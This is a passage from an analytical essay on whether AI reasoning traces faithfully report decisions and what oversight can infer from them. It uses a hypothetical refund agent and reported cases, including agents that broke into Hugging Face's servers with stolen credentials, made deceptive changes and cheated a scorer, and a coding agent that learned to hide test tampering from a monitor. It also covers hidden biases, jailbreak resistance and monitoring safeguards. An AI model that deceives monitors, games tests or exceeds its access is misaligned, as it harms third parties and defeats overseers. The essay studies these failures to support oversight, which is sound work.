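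A misreport does less damage here. If the agent acts on the receipt but writes about loyalty, the shop may first explain that loyalty doesn't matter. The agent's behavior won't change, so the shop will learn that it has the wrong reason and can look for another. When it finds the right one, the correction will work. A true report therefore saves time, but the correction works because the decision was properly formed.

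Agents in the Hugging Face attack sometimes corrected one another. One agent had found email credentials on a hacked machine and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a restricted dataset. It asked the other agents to approve or veto the plan. One of them vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the plan, noting the veto and the reason for it.

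It matters whether the agent stopped because of the reason it was given or because of the word "veto". An agent stopped by the reason should also refrain from approaching the researcher in some other way, whereas one stopped by the word might try another approach as soon as it noticed that nobody had vetoed that one. Some agents seem to have relied on such words. In METR's paraphrase, an agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that there were no "HOLDs" on them and apparently took this as permission to see what they gave access to. A tester could check by sending one agent the reason without the word and another the word with an irrelevant reason.

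The agents' main reason for the attack could also have been corrected, because it rested on a false belief. If their decisions were soundly formed, most of them should have lost interest in Hugging Face if OpenAI had told them that no scorer would read their transcripts, though they would presumably have cheated by submitting the computed flags. But the AI models that labelled the traces also found a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials in 66 of the 100 agents, and opportunistic exploration in 44. The agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers wrote that "even if all failed", the logs might contain something new.

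An agent like this might have continued after losing any one of its reasons. It may have had several good reasons, as Larry had two for going to the barber's. Or it may have wanted to continue and looked for reasons to, like the refund agent that always finds another argument for paying. An overseer who removes one reason at a time will have trouble with both agents, but only the first can eventually run out of reasons.

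### Forecasting behaviour in new cases

Predicting an agent's behavior from a trace means assuming that the agent will act on the same reasons next time, and that it will act differently when those reasons no longer apply. The first assumption requires a true report, and the second requires a properly formed decision.

The trace of one ExploitGym agent gives a basis for such a forecast. The agent had planned an experiment on the scorer that put its own task at risk. It estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases, while the risk was perhaps above 20%, and it called the experiment off. A reader might predict that the agent would have gone ahead if the risk had been 1%. This prediction fails if the agent called the experiment off because of something it did not write down, such as an instruction from another agent. It also fails if any mention of risk, however small, would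 have deterred the agent.

In the same incident, an agent that coordinated hundreds of others hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also run the programs it had to break into. It assigned agents to look for a connection. They found no evidence of one, and it then appeared to lose interest in the attack, as someone forecasting from its reasoning would have expected. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, and METR could not rule out that it had run out of budget.

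Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of such forecasts. In an invented example, a reader studies the traces of two refund agents and predicts what each will do with the same 100 claims. The first agent weighs the receipt but writes about loyalty, so its traces misreport sound decisions. The second has the stock phrase and truthfully cites the receipt. The reader knows that the shop has stopped refunds on sale goods and expects both agents to follow this rule.

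| Claims | Number | First agent: forecast and outcome | Second agent: forecast and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old customer, valid receipt, full price | 80 | Pays, pays | Pays, pays |
| New customer, valid receipt, full price | 8 | Refuses, **pays** | Pays, pays |
| Old customer, no receipt, full price | 6 | Pays, **refuses** | Refuses, refuses |
| Old customer, valid receipt, sale goods | 6 | Refuses, refuses | Refuses, **pays** |
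| Correct forecasts | | 86 | 94 |

The reader foresaw none of the six forbidden payments that the second agent made, even though her higher total for that agent makes its traces look like the better guide. The first agent decided every claim correctly. Both totals look respectable mainly because most claims were ordinary ones, whose outcomes she could have predicted from any account of the agents. A study of whether explanations help people predict a model should therefore report separately on cases where the stated reason is absent and cases where it is present but no longer affects the decision.

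Researchers can find such cases without planting anything. Arcuschin and colleagues reversed the question about the Ajay River, and Gemini usually gave the answer that its earlier reason had ruled out.

### Approving an action

A person who has to approve an agent's action can use its trace in two ways. She can treat the stated reasons as an argument and check them herself, or she can rely on the agent's verdict because the agent reasons well.

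If she checks the argument, neither property matters, because a valid proof is valid however its author came to think of it. The ExploitGym agents checked their most useful discovery this way. One agent suggested that anyone could compute the flags from public information, and another extracted its real flag from the program and confirmed that it matched the computed one. The second agent didn't need to know how the first had arrived at the idea, or whether it had explained this truthfully.

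But she has to check that the reasons are sufficient as well as true, or she will approve the refund for the coat. To do that, she has to consult the shop's rule, including the part the trace doesn't mention. The trace then saves her some work by suggesting where to look, and the approval rests on her own judgement.

If she relies on the agent's verdict, she needs a properly formed decision, because a verdict is useful to her only if different evidence would have changed it. She may not need a true report. An agent that always weighs the receipt properly but writes about loyalty can safely approve refunds if she knows from tests or a long record that its decisions follow the evidence. If the trace is her only evidence that the agent reasons well, she needs both a true report and a properly formed decision, because she is using the report to judge how the decision was formed.

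METR's researchers also had to rely on verdicts. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers checked what they could, but say that in practice they had to defer substantially to the agents.

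The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One reported on the "isolated diagnostics" change without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change. The analysts may have judged badly by giving that approval too much weight. But if an agent's confident account of itself makes a verdict milder regardless of the evidence, the verdict is deviantly formed, and a reader can't detect this from the analyst's stated reasons.

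Agents also relied too readily on one another. Near the end of the period, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could confirm the sender. One agent considered whether to verify a signature, noted that the message looked like it came from the right agent, and ran the attached script. It then announced that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorization. Anyone who read only the announcement would have assumed that the agent had checked the signature, but its reasoning contains no evidence that it did.

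### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers can use traces to support several kinds of premise, which have different requirements. The shop might tell its insurer that its monitor catches nearly all bad payments before the money leaves. That requires a reliable signal. Neither a true report nor a properly formed decision guarantees one, and the monitor may still have one when either is missing. The shop might add that the agent has no aims of its own, because none appear in its traces. That requires a true and complete report. Or it might claim that the agent refuses excluded claims *because* the rule excludes them, and will therefore follow next year's rule too. Since this is a forecast, it requires both a true report and a properly formed decision.

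OpenAI has made a claim of the first kind about the Hugging Face incident. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports the company's claim that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. That is easy to believe because the traces were so explicit, but it does not show that the agents' stated reasons were complete, or that a monitor would catch a future model whose traces reveal less.

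The five conditions in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* could outline a safety case built on monitoring. The trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, and it must match the model's computation. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour and do better than a monitor that has access only to actions. The third condition is stricter than a run-time monitor needs. None of the five requires the model's decisions to respond to its reasons, so a developer could satisfy them all without supporting the claim about next year's rule.

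Outsiders would also struggle to check such a case because many of the tests are private. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported on all five conditions, but no single company has reported on all of them.

Even a true report of a properly formed decision may not show that an agent is safe. A developer might argue that its agents are safe because their traces show that they recognize the limits of their task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often did recognize them. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another refrained from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. METR found that in most cases such concerns made no material difference to what the agents did. Nothing suggests that these agents misreported their concerns or that their decisions bypassed those concerns. They seem to have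 considered the limits and given them too little weight. The developer's argument therefore also needs the premise that an agent will give the limits enough weight when it has a strong reason to ignore them.

### A standard for stating the evidence

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight through traces should attach a short "licensing statement". It names the property claimed and the material examined, which may be the model's internal activity, its raw trace, a summary of the trace or an explanation written for users. Each step away from the internal activity can lose information, such as a doubt or a change of mind. Readers of the Hugging Face investigation may miss such details because OpenAI allowed only 30 raw excerpts of reasoning and the researchers had to paraphrase the rest.

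The statement then marks each link from model to trace to output to monitor as supported, unsupported or assumed. A link also counts as unsupported if tests of it were inconclusive. A conclusion is "licensed" if every link it requires is supported, and "not licensed" if any required link is unsupported. If no required link is unsupported but at least one is assumed, the conclusion is "conditionally licensed", and the statement must include a way to test each assumption.

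As an example, Li and colleagues imagine a university that wants to know whether its tutoring assistant gives in to misleading claims of authority. They fill in the statement with results from their own hint experiment:

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model to trace | Unsupported | Of the selected traces, 73% mention the expert's opinion, but tests of the model's internal activity did not establish that the mentions reflect how the hint worked. |
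| Trace to output | Assumed | The researchers did not test whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning. |
| Trace and output to monitor | Supported | The monitor classified all 22 cases correctly. |

The university may therefore use the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like these. It may treat the answers as based on the stated reasoning only if someone tests the second link. It may not show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

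Deviant formation would show up at the second link if the standard covered it. The template calls for checking whether the answer depends on the trace, which Li and colleagues suggest testing by cutting the trace short or editing it. They come closest to testing for the right kind of dependence when they propose editing "answer-relevant reasoning steps" and seeing whether the answer changes "in the predicted direction".

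Whether this is enough depends on the edit. If the tester reverses the stated reason, the agent with the stock phrase still pays, so the link correctly fails the test. If she deletes the reason instead, the agent may refuse, and the link would pass even though the agent had never weighed the receipt. The small models that copied the last line in Garcia's experiment would also pass, because their answers changed as a tester would predict.

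The standard could include a stricter test because it deliberately leaves the list of properties open. A researcher could name sound formation as the claimed property and count the second link as supported only if the answer changes when the stated reason is still present but no longer supports the answer. The template would also need a new row, because its chain begins with the model, while the most direct form of this test changes a fact in the task.

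Even without this addition, the standard is useful because it makes assumptions visible. The traces support the claim that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer only if they name what moved the agents and the AI models that labelled them read them correctly. The investigators had some indirect support for the first condition and did not check the second carefully. If we assume both, the standard licenses the claim conditionally, which agrees with METR's cautious wording that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an interest in the scorer.

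### What each use needs

The table assumes that the overseer has nothing but the trace to go on unless it states otherwise.

| Use | What the overseer infers | True report | Sound formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating an incident | These considerations moved the agent. | Needed | Not needed |
| Testing for a motive | A motive lay behind the failure. | Needed | Needed only to show that the agent failed on purpose |
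| Correcting the agent by changing its reasons | The agent will stop once its reason no longer supports the action. | Helps to find the reason | Needed |
| Forecasting new cases | The agent will act on these reasons and respond when they change. | Needed | Needed |
| Approving an action after checking the argument against all the relevant facts | The action is justified. | Not needed | Not needed |
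| Approving an action on the agent's verdict | The verdict follows the evidence. | Needed, unless tests or a long record show that the agent reasons well | Needed |
| Making a safety case | The system is safe enough for this use. | Needed if a premise states why the agent acts | Needed if a premise states that the agent will respond to reasons |

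## Which safeguards work against misreports?

Investigators, forecasters and anyone who approves a payment based on what the refund agent says all need its trace to show what caused its decision. Some safeguards preserve the accuracy a model's traces already have, while others try to make the traces more accurate or check them against another source. These safeguards do much less to improve how the model decides.

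### Keeping graders away from the trace

In reinforcement learning, a model's reward often depends on a grader, usually another language model, that reads the record of each attempt. If that record includes the trace, part of the reward depends on how the trace reads.

Suppose a grader marks down the thieving agent whenever its trace mentions the account it wants to pay. The agent can raise its score by giving up its aim or by no longer writing about it. The grader can't tell these apart, and leaving the aim out of the trace may well be easier to learn. If the agent learns to do that, it keeps a bad aim that anyone could previously read in the trace, and the trace now misreports its reasoning.

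Baker and colleagues produced this effect at OpenAI in 2025. They trained a coding agent on tasks where it could pass the tests by tampering with them, which its instructions forbade. When they rewarded it only for passing, it cheated more and more, and it described the cheating so openly in its traces that a monitor reading only the traces caught nearly all of it. They then trained another agent to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. This agent cheated less and solved more tasks properly, but it still cheated at a significant rate. The monitor caught almost none of this cheating because the traces looked like ordinary work on the problem.

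Early in training, the agent under this pressure solved more tasks properly and cheated no more often than the agent trained without it. Later it began to conceal its cheating, which the researchers noticed only because they could detect cheating independently, by undoing the agent's changes to the tests. A developer without such a check would see the monitor stop raising flags and might conclude that the agent had stopped cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest not applying such pressure to reasoning traces, even if the resulting model is somewhat less capable or costs more to run. They call these drawbacks a "monitorability tax".

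Their experiment also shows that this safeguard does not improve the decisions themselves, since the agent whose traces nobody had graded cheated more. If the refund agent has a stock phrase that gives the right result on every training claim, it earns full reward whether or not anyone grades its trace. But if a grader prefers careful-sounding traces, the agent might learn to write a paragraph weighing the shop's rules before it produces "claim approved", and its decision would then be both deviantly formed and misreported.

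### Graders that saw traces by mistake

Two leading developers have broken this rule by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's traces to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, at least the second such incident at the company. OpenAI later built a system to detect such mistakes and found that graders had seen traces while it trained several of its models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

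OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done no substantial harm, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. The models' results on the monitorability measure from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* also stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

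But the same evidence would also fit a rare but serious effect. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a power-seeking aim in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that marks down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the aim while every average stayed the same. Redwood estimates a chance of about 3% that the mistake suppressed mentions of such aims, or of something similarly worrying. The small share of affected attempts doesn't rule this out, because even a tiny fraction of a leading developer's training may be larger than most published experiments on the question.

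OpenAI also reported experiments in which grading the trace did not change properties such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments exposed more attempts to grading than the training of any released model had. So a little grading does not necessarily make a trace unreliable. But some properties may change faster than others, and Redwood Research would like to see the same experiments test whether a model stops mentioning bad aims.

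Training a model to write acceptable answers can change its traces even if the grader never sees them, because the same network writes both. A model trained on an earlier model's output may also inherit that model's habits. Redwood thinks either effect could easily matter more than the accidental grading. Compressing long traces to save money is another risk. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that compression methods made models more likely to follow a hint without disclosing it.

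### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

Keeping reasoning traces out of grading may not be enough to keep them open. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, small models became less open under ordinary reinforcement learning, although no grader read their traces. They learned to cheat on coding tests while their traces described routine debugging. OpenAI's agent had instead become more open, perhaps because it was a stronger model working on longer tasks and had more planning to do in writing.

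Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to train models to disclose more about what influenced their answers. They gave a model a question with a hint, such as the user's own opinion, and the same question without it. A second model, the simulator, read the trace from the hinted version and predicted the answer to the unhinted one. If the model had followed the hint but its trace didn't mention this, the simulator's prediction was usually wrong. The model then rewrote its trace to mention the hint's influence, and Hase and Potts kept the rewrite only if the simulator now predicted correctly. They trained the model towards traces that led to correct predictions and away from traces that didn't.

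Concealing the influence loses reward, because the simulator's prediction has to match what the model actually did without the hint. So although the reward depends on what the trace contains, which seems to break the rule about grading traces, it doesn't encourage concealment. This protection covers only the influences that the training tests.

They scored the result with the geometric mean of two rates:

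G = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers left alone)

A model that reported following every hint would score zero, because the monitor would flag every uninfluenced answer. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, G rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor caught 87% of the influenced answers, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others. Simply instructing Qwen3-235B to reason faithfully worked much less well.

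In one example of what the training changed, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband had said he was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b writes that the offence is minor and answers "no". After training, it writes that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", but that it will adjust its response "to align with your perspective". It still answers "no", so the user now knows that the answer repeats her own opinion but gets no better advice.

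Hase and Potts intended this. They take no position on what a model should count as good evidence, and say a trained model may defer to a supposed Stanford professor as much as it did before training. A monitor that saw only the answers did about equally well throughout training, which suggests that the gains came from the traces.

The method worked much less well on hints against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. In Qwen3-235B, G rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. A refund agent trained this way might learn to admit that a customer's loyalty had swayed it towards a refund, but not that her complaint had swayed it against one.

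### Routing the decision through the trace

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a form of training that needs no judge of the trace at all. It aims at three properties. The trace should be *sufficient*, so that someone who reads it can tell what the answer will be. It should be *complete*, so that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known. And it should be *necessary*, so that changing the trace changes the answer. With *P* for the prompt, *C* for the trace and *A* for the answer, completeness means

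I(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0

where I is the information that *P* still gives about *A* when *C* is known. An unmentioned hint that changes the answer breaks this condition.

The model attempts its tasks and earns its rewards as usual, but training updates the network differently. In the most successful version, CoT Gradient, only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the update, so the model learns less from shortcuts that run straight from prompt to answer. Another version stops the answer from drawing on the prompt while the update is calculated.

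| Task | Effect on the trace | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with a professor's guess that is right 75% of the time (1 billion parameters) | All the versions made the models mention the hint much more often. | With CoT Gradient, the model gave more correct answers when the hint was wrong. |
| Repairing code, with reward for passing visible tests (4 and 12 billion parameters) | Three of the four versions made the cheat much more visible. | The models still cheated. |
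| Mathematics with no hints in training and wrong hints afterwards (7 billion parameters) | With CoT Gradient, about 90% of traces that followed a hint revealed it at least implicitly. After ordinary training, fewer and fewer did. | The model followed wrong hints about as often as after ordinary training. |

In the coding task, the cheat was to write the expected result of each visible test into the program. In one trace, a model trained with CoT Gradient lists some inputs that the faulty code can't handle, then presents a program containing all eight expected results as the corrected version. A monitor could still see the cheat in that program.

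These safeguards generally don't change a model's decisions, but the arithmetic result is a partial exception. A model that has to include the hint in its working may have more chance to notice that the hint is wrong. However, the same training didn't make the larger model resist wrong hints in mathematics, so this benefit isn't reliable.

### Searching for what models leave out

This kind of training has to target a specific influence, and an operator may not know which influences to suspect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for them. A language model reads a small sample of the inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes features that might sway a decision. For each feature, it then writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without. The search flags a feature if it changes significantly more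 decisions in one direction than in the other and appears as a reason in the traces of at most 30% of the changed cases.

The researchers ran the search on seven models that decided on loans, job interviews and university places. It found influences that people had identified by hand in earlier studies, such as gender and race, and new ones such as a formal tone. Most changed the acceptance rate by 2 to 6 percentage points. To test the search, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and conceal the bias. The search found 85% of these planted biases.

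Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Neither reasoning trace mentioned religion. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the rejected application and as a concern outweighed by good credit in the approved one. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

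The lender now knows what to ask about, and a monitor can look for it. But the search doesn't change the model. Even if Claude disclosed that the applicant's religion had made a difference, it would still interpret the same debt differently depending on that religion. The search also doesn't show whether an influence is improper. Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgment to the user, since a model may also leave legitimate criteria out of its stated reasoning.

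The search can find only features that the language model proposes, and its edits may change more than they should. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed features for this reason. Comparisons between models also need care. Grok 4.1 Fast had few reported biases, partly because it often mentioned race and gender in its traces. Sometimes it mentioned them only to call them irrelevant, which the search could mistake for citing them as reasons.

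### Reading activations

A developer can also examine the model's internals, which the search doesn't examine, for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's choice of words. If the trace describes the model as still weighing the options when a probe already detects a settled answer, as in the studies of motivated reasoning, the developer has reason to doubt the trace.

She can also measure which text the answer depends on. For each token *t*, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* calculates *g*ₜ, which is how strongly a small change in the model's internal representation of that token would affect the answer it gave. The prompt's share of the total indicates how far the answer bypasses the trace:

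direct share = Σ(*g*ₜ over the prompt) / Σ(*g*ₜ over prompt, trace and answer)

The direct share correctly ranked two models by how often they acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. It was lower for Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, than for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, which did so in 54.3%. But with only two models, a useless measure would get the order right half the time, and another measure in the same study ranked them in the wrong order.

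Baker and colleagues list activations among the things developers would have to rely on if models learned to hide their intentions completely. Yang and colleagues caution that activation readings are hard for people to understand and don't always match what a model does. A reading can expose a false account of a decision, but it doesn't change the decision. If developers started rewarding models for satisfying a probe of their activations, the models might learn to fool it, as Baker and colleagues' agent learned to fool its monitor.

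### Asking the model separately

An operator can also ask the model, outside the original task, what led to its decision. The answer is useful if the model has some access to its own workings and no incentive to repeat a misreport from its chain of thought. The evidence on both conditions is mixed.

Hase and Potts cite a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own output did so more accurately than another model could. In their own experiments, Hase and Potts described the simulation test to Qwen3-235B before it wrote its trace, and its disclosures improved. They conclude that chat models can tell, to some extent, whether a hint decided their answer. This suggests that the model has some of the information a separate report would need, though the improved disclosures are not quite such a report.

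However, Arcuschin and colleagues cite a finding by Mayne and colleagues that language models can't reliably identify the smallest change to a question that would have changed their answer. Models in the experiment with planted thoughts also seldom admitted that an extreme thought had made them leave out Einstein.

A self-report is therefore most useful for suggesting what to test. If the refund agent's trace cites the receipt but its later report mentions loyalty, the shop should test both explanations by changing the prompt. Even if the trace and the report agree, they may share the same mistake. The model writes the report after deciding, so even a fully accurate report can't correct the decision.

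### What a perfect reporter would still do

Even if all these methods worked and no model ever misreported the basis of a decision, monitors would still make mistakes. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a model openly reports in its trace that it relied on a misleading hint in the question's metadata, and the monitor accepts this as reasonable use of the information.

The refund agent in case (c), with its stock phrase, would get past even a careful monitor. The table shows how the agent would fare under each safeguard, based on how the safeguards work. Nobody has run this experiment.

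| Safeguard | Result for the agent in case (c) |
|---|---|
| Keeping graders away from the trace | The agent never learns to disguise its trace, which truthfully cites the receipt. |
| Counterfactual simulation, with the receipt removed | The simulator predicts that the agent would refuse, and it does. |
| Routing the decision through the trace | The agent copies its approval from the trace, so the answer already depends on the trace. |
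| Searching for unmentioned influences | The receipt affects the decision and the trace cites it, so the search drops it. |
| Reading activations | The probe reads "approve", which is also what the trace says. |
| Asking the agent separately | The agent says that it paid because of the receipt, which is true. |

Hase and Potts also tried a version of their training that might reveal something wrong. It asks the model a related question instead of removing a hint. If that question happened to be about a coat from the sale, a simulator that had read the agent's trace and knew the shop's rule would predict a refusal, but the agent would pay the refund. Training would then favour a trace stating that any valid receipt brings approval. So far this version has improved the simulator's predictions by only about 2 percentage points, and on two of the four question sets the improvement came from the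 model's answers, not its traces. If it worked perfectly, the trace would contain a warning for the shop, but the agent could still refund the coat.

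## Which safeguards work against deviantly formed decisions?

To stop the refund agent from refunding the sale coat, the shop has to change how the agent decides or keep a badly formed decision from doing damage.

### Teaching a model to ignore a hint

Consistency training teaches a model to reach the same decision whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant detail. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reason through ordinary questions, then added a hint to each one, such as the user's guess at the answer. They trained the model to reproduce its original reasoning despite the hint, so nobody had to label the right answers.

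Chua and colleagues measured the result by comparing how often the model gave a particular wrong answer with and without a hint pointing to it. For the kind of hint used in training, the gap fell from 23 percentage points to 3. Across eight other influences, the average fell from 43 to 27. To test layout, one of the eight, they asked the model which of two texts was better and swapped the order of the texts. The model changed its verdict 51% of the time before training and 49% after. They suggest that layout is harder to train away because there is no added text for the model to ignore.

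In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used the method to train Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. On one test, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked harmful.

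Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the fixed targets. Their model answers the hinted question itself, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the question without the hint, scores each token *y*ₜ. Training reduces

δₜ = log p_new(*y*ₜ | hinted prompt, *y*₍<ₜ₎) − log p_old(*y*ₜ | plain prompt, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

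which is large when a token is much more likely with the hint than it was for the original model without it. Models trained this way adopted a user's wrong answer 8.1% of the time, compared with 15.4% before training and 11.2% with fixed targets. The method also largely avoided the side effects of fixed targets, which in one case cost a model 28 points on a maths benchmark.

All these studies tested whether models resist wrong hints and jailbreaks, not whether their decisions depend on how well supported they are. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) came closer to testing this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They applied four kinds of consistency training to two small models and tested them with both correct and wrong hints. The training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones, even when the researchers used the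 correct answers to choose the training targets.

This behavior isn't necessarily a fault. "I believe the answer is B" from an unknown user is equally good evidence for B whether or not B is right, and a model that can't work out the answer itself can't distinguish the two cases. But the behavior suggests that the models learned to give a certain kind of text less weight, regardless of how strong it was as evidence. To show that a model weighs hints as evidence, a tester would have to vary the reliability of their source.

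The training also left in place the mechanism by which hints affect the answer. Before training, much of the hints' influence passed through a few attention heads, which are parts of the network that carry information from one point in the text to another. After training, Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to the values they had without the hint, which corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused. The researchers also tested hints at the end of the prompt, whereas every hint in training had come before the question. Two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect of hints in the new position.

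The stock phrase is harder to train away than the influence of a hint, because the receipt that triggers it is relevant to the decision. If the shop trained the agent to make the same decision with and without a receipt, the agent would no longer refuse claims that lack one. The shop could instead train it to treat claims that mention a "receipt" the same as claims that mention "proof of purchase". That would help if the habit depended on one word, but the agent might start using its stock phrase for both.

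Consistency training also reinforces whatever the model does without the hint, so Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model had handled safely. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that such training made models less likely to exploit flaws in their rewards but more likely to agree with a user's mistakes. They used models deliberately trained to misbehave (108, according to the abstract *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*). They recommend retesting a model's safety after consistency training.

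Training a model to reproduce the original reasoning may also make its reporting less honest. That reasoning never mentions the hint, so the model may learn to omit the hint even when it still follows it. One of the four methods that Gupta and colleagues compared does not reward this omission, because its reward depends only on how often the model gives the hinted answer.

### Training with hints that are right half the time

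In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning on questions that came with a claim about what most people choose. The claim was right half the time, so following it brought no advantage. The model received a reward for a right answer and a penalty for following a wrong claim, but nothing extra for agreeing with a right one.

After training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on new questions rose from 70.1% to 83.3% when the question included a wrong claim, and from 83.8% to 91.9% when it included a right one. The balance of right and wrong claims in training mattered. A copy trained only on wrong claims resisted them, but it changed its answer more often when a right claim was added. Its answer stayed the same in 71.2% of those cases, down from 90.4% before training.

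Layout was again harder to fix. When the right answer was the second of two options, the model chose it 47.7% of the time before the balanced training and 40.9% after.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model on examples of correct reasoning. In a sample of 50 traces, 89% contained remarks such as "I should not let popular opinion influence my judgment", but only 12% applied any knowledge of the subject. A monitor that took such remarks as a sign that a decision was soundly formed would often have been wrong.

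The balanced training is still meant to make the answer independent of the claim. Wang and colleagues mention an experiment in which the trained model did not reject legitimate authority, which is closer to a test of support, and they call for broader tests.

The shop could apply the same principle to receipts. If half the training claims with a valid receipt were for sale goods, the receipt alone would not predict the reward, and the agent would have to consider the rule. This approach seems untested on a habit like the stock phrase. The agent might learn a second stock phrase for the word "sale", so the shop would need to test the agent on an exclusion that never appeared in training.

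### Repeating and rewording a claim

A shop that can't retrain its agent can run each claim several times and accept the majority verdict. This works against occasional errors. Suppose each run independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a certain claim. The chance that at least three of five runs approve it is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.009

or less than 1%. But if the stock phrase leads to a wrong approval in 90% of runs, the majority will approve the claim 99% of the time. Repetition makes the result worse when the error comes from a strong habit.

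Rewording or rearranging the claim between runs can expose a habit that depends on the claim's wording or layout. In Chua and colleagues' layout test, for instance, swapping the order of the texts showed that about half of GPT-3.5's verdicts were unstable. This check misses any habit that survives the change, and von Recum and colleagues found that rewording can also make a model slightly worse at everything. Each extra run also costs the shop money.

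### Deriving the decision a second time

A second model can check whether the stated reasons justify the verdict. The shop removes the verdict from the trace, gives the second model the remaining reasons and the shop's rule, and asks it to approve the claim, refuse it or mark it as undecided. The shop holds the payment if the agent approved the claim but the second model didn't.

The shop has to remove the verdict because the second model might copy it, the way many small models copied a wrong last line. Garcia suspects that models trained to grade reasoning step by step have a similar weakness and may reward a step for stating the answer rather than for its reasoning.

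The second model needs the third option, "can't tell", for cases like the coat. The agent's trace mentions the valid receipt but not the sale, so a second model that could only approve or refuse would probably approve. One that has been given the rule and can answer "can't tell" should report that the trace doesn't show whether the coat was in the sale.

If the second model agrees, it judges that the stated reasons support the approval, but this doesn't show that the agent approved the refund because they support it. The agent with the stock phrase will pass this check on every full-price claim with a valid receipt, because the receipt does justify those refunds. An agent that approves a refund because the customer has been with the company for nine years, but cites her receipt, will also pass.

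False reports could often pass this check. Chua and colleagues found that 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses on one benchmark contained biased but coherent reasoning, which was logically valid and supported the answer. For example, the model normally reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, but when given a hint towards another answer, it argued that oil can break down and increase those nutrients. A second model given only this argument would probably reach the hinted answer too. Consistency training lowered the share of such responses to 15.1%.

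The second model may also share the agent's fault, particularly if it comes from the same developer or was trained on the same data. Choosing a model from another family may not be enough, since Garcia's wrong answer lines misled small models from several families. Nobody seems to have measured how many deviantly formed decisions a second derivation would catch.

### One hundred approvals

In an invented example, the shop selects 100 approvals with good stated reasons, each citing a valid receipt that a clerk has confirmed is genuine. A second model reads the reasons without the verdict and approves 92 of the claims. The shop then reruns the agent on those 92 claims with the receipt placed after the customer's history instead of before it, and the agent refuses 5 of them.

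| Result | What the shop can conclude | What it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 traces cite a valid receipt. | Each trace gives a true reason that is normally sufficient. | The receipt moved the agent, or was sufficient for this particular claim. |
| The second model agrees on 92. | The stated reasons support these approvals, as far as the second model can judge. | The agent approved because of that support. |
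| It doesn't agree on 8. | Someone should look at these claims before the shop pays. | The agent decided badly. Its trace may omit a step, or the second model may be wrong. |
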